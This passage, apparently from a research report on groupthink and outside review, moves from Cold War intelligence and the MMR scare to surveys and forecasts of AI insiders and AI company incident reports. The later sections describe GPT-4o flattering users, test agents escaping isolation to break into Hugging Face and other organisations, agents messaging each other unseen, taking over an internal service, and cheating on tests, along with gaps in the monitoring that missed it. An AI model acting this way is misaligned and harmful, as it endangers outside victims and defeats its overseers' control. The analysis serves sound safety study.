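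Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the true number. When the panel found no evidence of a new kind of submarine-detection system, it suggested that the Soviet Union might have already deployed one and kept it hidden. The CIA's analysts later reasoned the same way about Iraq.

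The organisers had chosen members for this panel who were known to hold a harder view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised this in 1978 because the panel represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. Its members agreed with each other at least as much as the insiders did. Pipes's defenders say that he was right about Soviet military doctrine, which did include plans for fighting a nuclear war, and that the CIA had been too ready to assume that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. They may be right, but that doesn't excuse the panel's treatment of missing evidence. The panel's conclusions also leaked to the press, where readers could not check them against the classified evidence.

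Before the Iraq war, Pentagon staff from outside the intelligence agencies went back through intelligence reports, looking for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda that the agencies had missed. The staff, who worked for the Pentagon's head of policy, Douglas Feith, told senior officials in 2002 that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a mature relationship. They listed a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, as a known contact, although the agencies doubted that it had happened. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that they had met. It also found no sign that Iraq and al-Qaeda had worked together on attacks against the United States.

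Feith argued that his staff were only questioning the experts' assumptions, as critics of groupthink recommend. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found their work legal but inappropriate, partly because they had not made clear to officials how far they disagreed with the intelligence agencies. Their White House briefing included a slide criticising the agencies' methods. They had left that slide out when they briefed the CIA's director, so he had no chance to answer it.

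The intelligence agencies that were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons were closer to right about its ties to al-Qaeda, which was the judgment Feith's staff challenged. Someone who distrusted experts in general would have had no way to tell which of the two judgments was wrong.

### Parents and the MMR vaccine

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper on 12 children with developmental problems, most of them autistic. Parents or doctors of eight of the children linked the start of the symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield called for separate vaccines for the three diseases, and parents' groups and newspapers took up the demand. The government and nearly all vaccine specialists held that MMR was safe, and they were right. In 2002 a Danish study of more than 537,000 children found that autism was no more common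 among those who had received the vaccine than among those who hadn't.

The parents knew their own children, and many were right about when they had first noticed something wrong. But children usually get the vaccine at about the age when signs of autism appear. Suppose 500,000 children are vaccinated each year, 1% of them develop autism for reasons unrelated to the vaccine, and their parents first notice the signs at times spread evenly over two years around the injection. About 200 families a year would then first notice signs in the month after the injection. Only a comparison with unvaccinated children could show whether the vaccine was the cause.

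The proportion of English children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, and measles returned. Another outsider, the journalist Brian Deer, did most to discredit the original paper. He knew less medicine than Wakefield, but he checked the records and found that lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers had paid Wakefield, that campaigners had helped to recruit some of the children, and that the paper misreported their medical histories. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

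### What the useful outsiders had in common

Comparing these cases can show how the outsiders who helped differed from those who did harm, but not how often outsiders are right, because these cases are famous examples too.

| Outsiders | What they knew | How they came to be involved | Who weighed their claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep farmers | Sheep, grazing and the local land | The fallout landed on their farms | Officials, who ignored them until the experiment failed |
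| AIDS activists | How patients behaved in trials | They or their friends were ill | Statisticians and trial researchers |
| Team B's panel on Soviet aims | Soviet history and military policy | Organisers picked them for their views | Intelligence officials, then politicians and the press |
| Feith's staff | Old intelligence reports | They worked for officials who suspected a link | Senior officials, partly without the agencies present |
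| MMR campaigners | When symptoms had appeared | Their children were ill, and some met through campaigns | Newspapers and other parents |

Formal expertise does not distinguish the outsiders who corrected experts from those who misled them. Pipes and his colleagues misled experts despite having far better credentials than the farmers, who corrected them. The farmers and activists were right about things they had seen for themselves, but the activists did worse on which drugs worked. The MMR parents had also seen something for themselves, but their observations could not show whether the vaccine caused autism.

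How outsiders are chosen matters more when they are giving an opinion. Nobody picked the farmers for their views on fences. Team B's organisers knew roughly what the panel would conclude before it met, so its conclusion added little evidence. An AI company could do the same in the opposite direction by hiring reviewers known to think its products are safe.

Deciding who should weigh an outsider's claims is harder. Insiders may dismiss a good objection, as the scientists in Cumbria did, and politicians or journalists may be unable to recognise a bad one. The activists were lucky to find statisticians who understood the trials and were willing to change them.

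A test can sometimes show whether outsiders or experts are right, without anyone having to judge between them. The farmers' claim about fenced sheep took only a few weeks in a field to test. Nobody could test claims about Soviet intentions that way in 1976, so people had much more reason to ask who had chosen the outsiders and why.

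## Surveys and forecasts: how alike AI insiders are, and how accurate

Groups of rocket engineers, intelligence analysts and bankers have made serious errors together, but that doesn't show that the people who build and study advanced AI are making one now. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed these insiders and studied their forums, and some of the insiders' forecasts can now be checked against what happened. The interviews and surveys mostly measure how alike the insiders are. People who think alike may still be right, and only the forecasts measure accuracy.

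### Reading, funding and careers

In a 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities that hold the AI safety community together: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They sketch a career that resembles many real ones. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks. In the evenings, he or she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. When friends, reading, careers advice and research all come from one community, an error in any of them can easily spread to the rest.

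In 2022 much of the community's money came from the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. Shortly before the bankruptcy, the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its staff's minds about the risks of AI. Few communities offer critics that much. But the same staff would have judged the essays, so one that attacked an assumption they all shared might have struggled to win.

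The field also publishes much of its research outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a "parallel universe" in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own papers without leaving the community. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains that someone who expects AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to spend on writing. Publishing this way means that fewer outsiders read the work before other people rely on it.

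Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had spent several years among effective altruists, warned in 2020 that the movement valued agreement too highly. She accepted that agreement saves time, since a team that keeps debating the scientific method won't get much done. But a movement unsure how to do the most good needs people to point out its mistakes. In her experience, members welcomed small disagreements but took fundamental ones as a sign that the critic didn't belong. Some told her they shared her worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. Janis would have attributed their silence to fear of punishment rather than groupthink, but such silence leaves a leader just as badly informed.

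Cremer's clearest figures are about ethics. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, compared with 23% of philosophers in a separate survey. She thought that either consequentialism is correct or something about the movement, such as its reading lists or whom it attracts, makes its members converge. People who agree about ethics can still make very different mistakes about how an AI system will behave, so these figures are only indirect evidence of correlated error. Cremer also said she had little data on how similarly effective altruists think.

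The funding and careers that Cremer worried about increasingly lead to the AI companies. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) says he thinks AI safety needs both people who try to influence the companies by working with them and people who put public pressure on them, but that too many choose to work with the companies. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, once made a grant that bought a seat on OpenAI's board, and has never directly funded campaigns for a pause in AI development. Its chief executive later left for Anthropic. Constellation, a shared workspace for safety researchers, has many offices for company staff. Douglas understands that it withdrew access from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, for being too confrontational. He has heard of people who apply for safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a job at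 an AI company.

Some of this is hearsay, as Douglas makes clear, and plenty of people criticise organisations they hope to join. But the incentive can matter even if nobody is dishonest. A young researcher who wants a job at Anthropic next year has a reason to soften criticism of the company today. If hundreds of researchers do the same, their public statements will all be biased in the same direction, even if their private opinions vary a lot.

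### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and a large sample of American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups had very different expectations.

| | Anthropic staff | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% of adults |
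| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their own job by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. They disagreed about the future. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for American economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% among staff and 5.4% among the public.

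Agreement of 91% is high for any question about the future, and it has several possible causes. People who expect great things from AI are more likely to apply to Anthropic. Once there, they use AI all day and see how quickly it improves. They also have a financial interest in its success. The survey can't separate these causes, and only some of them would lead to error.

The two groups seem to reason in much the same way. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree mainly because their experience of AI differs, rather than because they hold rival theories of the economy. If so, a member of the public who joined a discussion at Anthropic would have less experience of AI than the staff and would not bring a theory they had overlooked.

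### How much insiders disagree

Experts can agree about the pace of AI and still disagree deeply about its dangers. Published estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe range from 99%, from computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, from AI pioneer Yann LeCun. In *The Problem*, a MIRI essay, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's. Experts' views would not vary this much if they were all repeating one another.

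Even so, the estimates aren't independent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. He says he gives lower figures in public to take account of people he knows who are less worried. Anyone who averages Hinton's public figure with his colleagues' estimates is therefore counting the colleagues twice.

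LeCun is not part of the AI safety community, so the full range exaggerates how much its members disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 members between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like existing language models, but larger and with some additions, while four expected something quite different. Seven at least partly accepted the field's standard story, in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and two rejected it. The interviewer had expected less opposition to the standard views.

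When the interviewer asked what mistakes the community had made, common answers included insularity, too little independent thought and too much reliance on theory. These answers support the charge of monoculture, but they also weaken it a little, because they show that some insiders have noticed the problem. The interviewer picked people partly for their diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate the disagreement among insiders. But everyone interviewed took the existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample lacked both ends of the argument, which would understate it.

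The forum discussion of AI safety's shared reading list, described earlier, includes an example of the community correcting itself. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, had argued that the classic case for a sudden catastrophe confused the jump to human-level AI with the jump from there to superintelligence, and that this made such a catastrophe look more likely than it was. The forum post reasonably cited this as a sign that more unexamined assumptions remained, but an insider had found this one.

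In a later exchange on the same forum, an effective altruist complained that people in AI safety took it for granted that superhuman AI would arrive soon. A commenter replied that researchers at a recent safety conference were much less certain, and were also worried about inequality, war and climate change. The poster agreed and limited the complaint to effective altruists who work on AI safety. The accusation of monoculture probably fits that group better than the whole field.

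The disagreement is wider among AI experts in general. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and others saw future AI as an agent that humans might not be able to control. The table gives average agreement with three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

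| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there were only about ten of them, and most came from one Cambridge fellowship, which Field also belonged to. Their answers may reflect that fellowship more than safety researchers in general. The two camps were also less opposed than they sound, since 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

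Field also asked how well people knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. About 63% of respondents, and 70% of academics, had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The people least worried about AI also knew least about such ideas. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain them better. But the lack of worry could instead cause the lack of knowledge, because someone who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to learn the vocabulary.

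An academic who disagrees with the safety researchers might have found a flaw in their arguments, or might never have heard the arguments. Both cases would show up in a survey as diversity of opinion, so an organisation that wants useful disagreement from outsiders would have to ask them for their reasons.

Some insiders disagree publicly with their employers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in the AI safety newsletter *AISN #81* that on 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. In the following days, the heads of leading AI companies called for development to slow down. Coxon's resignation drew much public attention to the risk, but it also left Anthropic with one fewer internal dissenter. If worried staff tend to leave, those who remain will become more alike.

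### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests but mostly lacked special knowledge of AI. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

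When the institute scored the early questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard that July. On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Across all the tournament's subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' advantage was specific to AI.

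More recent forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted in six months usually took six to 18 months.

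| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
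| *AI 2027*, a scenario | The largest AI company has $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The mathematics forecast is the worst in the table. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences took part in that survey, and their median answer was about 28 years too late. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress of this kind, a forecast that the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". The progress in mathematics also makes the Anthropic staff's answer about Nobel-level discoveries look better than the public's, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

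Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and belongs to the movement whose forecasts he is assessing. He had also argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some motive to conclude that sceptics were wrong. But he reports and explains his own mistakes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misread early test scores, which tended to grow exponentially, so that a rise from 2% to 4% represented about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

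Many forecasters probably made the same two mistakes because they were looking at the same charts. Insiders and outsiders shared this correlated error, and the outsiders' errors were larger. Averaging the two groups' forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad would have given about 5.5%, further from the truth than the experts' 8.6%. On this subject, adding generalist outsiders to a panel of AI experts would have made its forecasts less accurate.

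At least one group within the AI safety community made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario described, and raised this to about 75% in July. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. The group had chosen the path they considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, but they still underestimated revenue. So the community didn't share a single error about timing. Its boldest members overestimated the pace of AI progress, while Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, underestimated it.

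How accurate AI insiders appear also depends on which forecasts are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects high-profile public predictions and finds that four of the five it has settled were wrong. The wrong ones include claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would have made radiologists obsolete. Five hand-picked forecasts are too few to show much, and extravagant predictions are more likely to attract attention. The ledger also marks each forecast as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never comes true. Still, it is a reminder that a company leader's most quotable prediction may be much less accurate than that leader's average one.

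Prominent sceptics outside the industry have made bad forecasts as well. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, danluu checked the record of one of the most widely cited. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion that year to $201 billion in 2025. Zitron's independence from the industry's thinking didn't make him accurate on this question. Cautious forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one.

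### From forecasting AI to judging its safety

Company leaders have forecast AI's capabilities better than most people, but that doesn't show that they are right about its safety. A leader who wants to attract investors has an incentive to predict fast progress, and because progress has been fast, that incentive happened to favor accurate forecasts. The same leader has an incentive to believe that the company's safeguards are good enough, whether or not they are.

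Risk estimates also depend on how dangerous AI would be, not just how fast it advances. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 40% chance of extremely capable AI this century, and a 1% chance that such AI would then wipe out humanity. The overall risk is then 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' estimate in 2022. If recent progress convinces the sceptic that extremely capable AI is certain to arrive, the risk rises to 1%, still only a third of the AI experts' 3%. To match the experts, the sceptic would also have to change their mind about how dangerous such AI would be, and mathematics scores provide little evidence about that.

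The institute that ran the tournament found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on its early questions and how worried they were about extinction. In 2023, to find out why people disagree so much, it also had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, many of them superforecasters, discuss AI risk for eight weeks. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each side could explain the other's arguments well. So unfamiliarity with the arguments, which Field emphasises, can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement.

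Waiting won't settle the disagreement either. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by odds of only about 1.03 to 1, because both groups thought survival very likely. The Mathematical Olympiad result favoured the experts by nearly 4 to 1. Forecasters of AI capability get results like that every few months and can correct themselves, as Todd did by the end of 2025, but people who estimate the risk of catastrophe get almost no such feedback.

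Safety is also harder to demonstrate than capability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* points out that one success can prove that an AI system can do something, whereas a safety claim is that the system won't do something, even when a user tries to make it misbehave. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. For one in a million, it takes about 3 million. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use and that the system doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

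A small pilot study in the same paper suggests that researchers in the field rarely have their safety claims checked by anyone else. It covered ten papers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. One person coded all ten papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with outside checks could be as high as 28%. Because nearly every paper admitted limitations, the researchers seem to know that their evidence is incomplete but lack people to test their claims.

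Smaller safety questions could supply some of the missing feedback. Before each release, a company could ask its staff, some academics and some outside testers how likely it is that anyone will break a particular safeguard within a month. After a few dozen releases and safeguards, it could check whether the outsiders' errors differed from the staff's. This would reveal much less about failures nobody had thought to ask about.

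## Incident reports: what AI companies knew and missed

When an AI system misbehaves in public, its developer sometimes publishes an account of what went wrong. These accounts are the AI industry's closest equivalent to the inquiries into Challenger and Iraq, though the companies write them about themselves. Two accounts by OpenAI are detailed enough to show when staff noticed a problem and what the company did next.

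### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release the next day, realised by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and began returning users to the old version on Monday.

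OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to release a sycophantic model update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour mostly looked good, and the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert staff who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their doubts, but released it because of the good results with users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

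Some testers were worried about GPT-4o's tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on it. Yet the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the safety checks that could block a release mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI's managers therefore knew that testers had doubts without knowing what the problem was.

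The good results with users were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers, and then used the same kind of ratings to judge it in the trial. A model that has learned to please users will do well on such a test even if its answers are bad for them. Because the training and the trial shared this error, the trial was unlikely to reveal it. The testers relied on their own judgment, which was more independent of the training.

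The weight the testers' doubts deserved depends on how often they had doubts. Suppose one update in five is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 50% chance of being bad, which is easily enough to justify a delay. If they also feel uneasy about 80% of the good ones, the chance stays at 20% and their unease is worthless as a warning. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but does not say how testers felt about the others.

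The testers spoke up and the people in charge considered what they said, so groupthink is a poor description of this decision. OpenAI mentions no pressure on the testers to agree, though a company might leave that out. Like Boisjoly on the night before the Challenger launch, the testers could not quantify their concern. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says OpenAI's statements suggest that it released the update prematurely, but OpenAI mentions no deadline.

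OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It could have made that rule without outsiders. But the public helped expose the problem, because OpenAI was monitoring users' feedback when it changed its mind.

### The weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier occasions when its staff saw part of the problem.

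| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no decision |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff shut it down, made repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
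| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed the intrusion into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began. The victim company detected the intrusion first, and for a few days OpenAI thought it might be a victim too.

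OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise that agents were exchanging messages or why it mattered. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers said the agents had done this before the breach without the company's knowledge. But one team had seen the exchanges in May, as had the responders who investigated the June alert. What these employees knew did not reach the people who could have connected the events.

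### The employees who warned executives

Two employees had raised a broader concern months earlier in emails to top executives, according to the New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

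*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, includes a reply from OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, that does not contradict the emails. He said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts promptly when outside researchers report weaknesses. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its security faster.

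The employees seem to have been right about the monitoring. Before the intrusion, OpenAI mainly monitored its models' reasoning when staff used them for coding, and did so much less in research tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. Even so, the executives had heard about this type of weakness before the intrusion and, according to the employees, did not fix it.

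It is less clear that the release schedule caused the intrusion. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of the damage, so a deadline for releasing it cannot explain why its test continued. Schedule pressure could still have contributed indirectly, by leaving tests of all OpenAI's models poorly monitored. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part in the intrusion. The Times saw the messages, but its description is too short for outsiders to judge how specific the warnings were.

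Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, starting before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Staff worried that spies could steal OpenAI's secrets, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Spying is a different danger from agents getting out of a test, but the complaints suggest the same priorities, as does the accusation by the three dismissed safety researchers that OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety.

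### Which explanation fits

Of the possible explanations, confusion between teams has the most support in OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and several of its remedies concern who must be told about such behaviour and who can stop a test. A hacking alert is also easy to dismiss when it comes from a hacking test. But a company might prefer this explanation because muddled responsibilities are less embarrassing than executives ignoring a warning.

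Part of what happened fits what Vaughan called normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term to AI, arguing that organisations were becoming less careful because unreliable systems had usually caused no harm. OpenAI was used to models that cheated. It describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem found in every leading language model, and says it had fixed the vast majority of the cheats it had seen. A responder who saw cheating as routine would have had less reason to stop the test on 27 June.

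However, nobody has published the on-call staff's reasoning on 27 June, whereas Vaughan could trace the acceptance of O-ring damage through years of flight reviews. On 5 July, staff clearly did treat the agents' behaviour as abnormal. They shut down the service, cancelled the agents' access and reported the flaw to the company that made the software. They closed the routes they knew about, but the agents still had a reason to look for others. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. By 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents were on the internet again.

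There is little sign of groupthink here. Two employees told executives what they thought, and responders investigated the alerts they received. Janis's theory applies to cohesive groups whose members want to agree, and no published account describes a meeting to discuss the alerts. Such a meeting might have helped, since someone could have mentioned what the other team had seen in May.

| Explanation | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face intrusion |
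|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Normalization of deviance | Possible, since staff had long discussed sycophancy | Plausible for the decision on 27 June |
| Schedule pressure | OpenAI mentions none | Good evidence on monitoring, weak on the decision to continue |
| Confusion between teams | Research on related risks had not reached the release process | Strong evidence |

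The most useful missing evidence would be the messages staff exchanged in late May and on 27 June. They could show whether the on-call staff knew about the earlier sighting, whom they consulted, and whether anyone mentioned a deadline. It would also help to know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If hundreds did, letting the test continue was a more understandable mistake than it looks now. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour, but explaining the managers' decisions would require access to emails and interviews with staff.

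One of OpenAI's new rules would help whichever explanation is right. If staff receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas at Thiokol the engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The rule will be harder to follow when a pause would delay a major release.

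### Similar incidents at other companies

OpenAI's culture is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because several of its competitors had incidents of the same kind. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check the records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on three occasions, the earliest in April, Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet during a test and broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped to run the tests.

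Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting its review, after missing them for up to three months. They involved only six of the 141,006 test runs it checked, so an outside auditor who sampled 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking even one of them. Anthropic found them because it searched specifically for runs in which a model had reached the internet. It knew what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure, and the evidence was already in its own records.

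Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August and, according to CTV News, also blamed an error by Irregular. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a list of these incidents, also records cases at OpenAI and Google that involved Irregular. Four companies therefore had the same testing partner, so their incidents are not four independent signs of bad company culture. One supplier's mistakes could affect all of them, much as one informant's claims turned up in several intelligence reports on Iraq.

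The supplier can't be the whole explanation either, because the Hugging Face intrusion came from OpenAI's own test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic had both turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure what their models could do, and relied on isolation to keep the tests safe. This practice had been less dangerous when models were worse at hacking. Anthropic concedes that watching the test records as they came in would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

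Evaluators outside the companies also made mistakes. From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, the British government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. Across 122 attempts, it found 19 cases in which agents took unapproved actions online, some aimed at real people. As far as the institute knows, nobody was harmed. It published a detailed report on 5 August.

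Google was slower to tell the public. Willison notes that Google had known since July that its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test in May, but confirmed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped once it recognised that its targets were real. Even if that view of the harm is reasonable, a prompt disclosure could have led other companies to check their own tests, as OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to do.

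## What outside reviewers of AI companies have found

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies that caused them. Since 2025, outsiders have checked a few of the companies' accounts. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation of the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. These reviews are direct evidence on whether outsiders notice what AI insiders miss, though most come from one small organisation.

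### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report failed to show it. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

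METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research by itself. This objection became more important later in the year.

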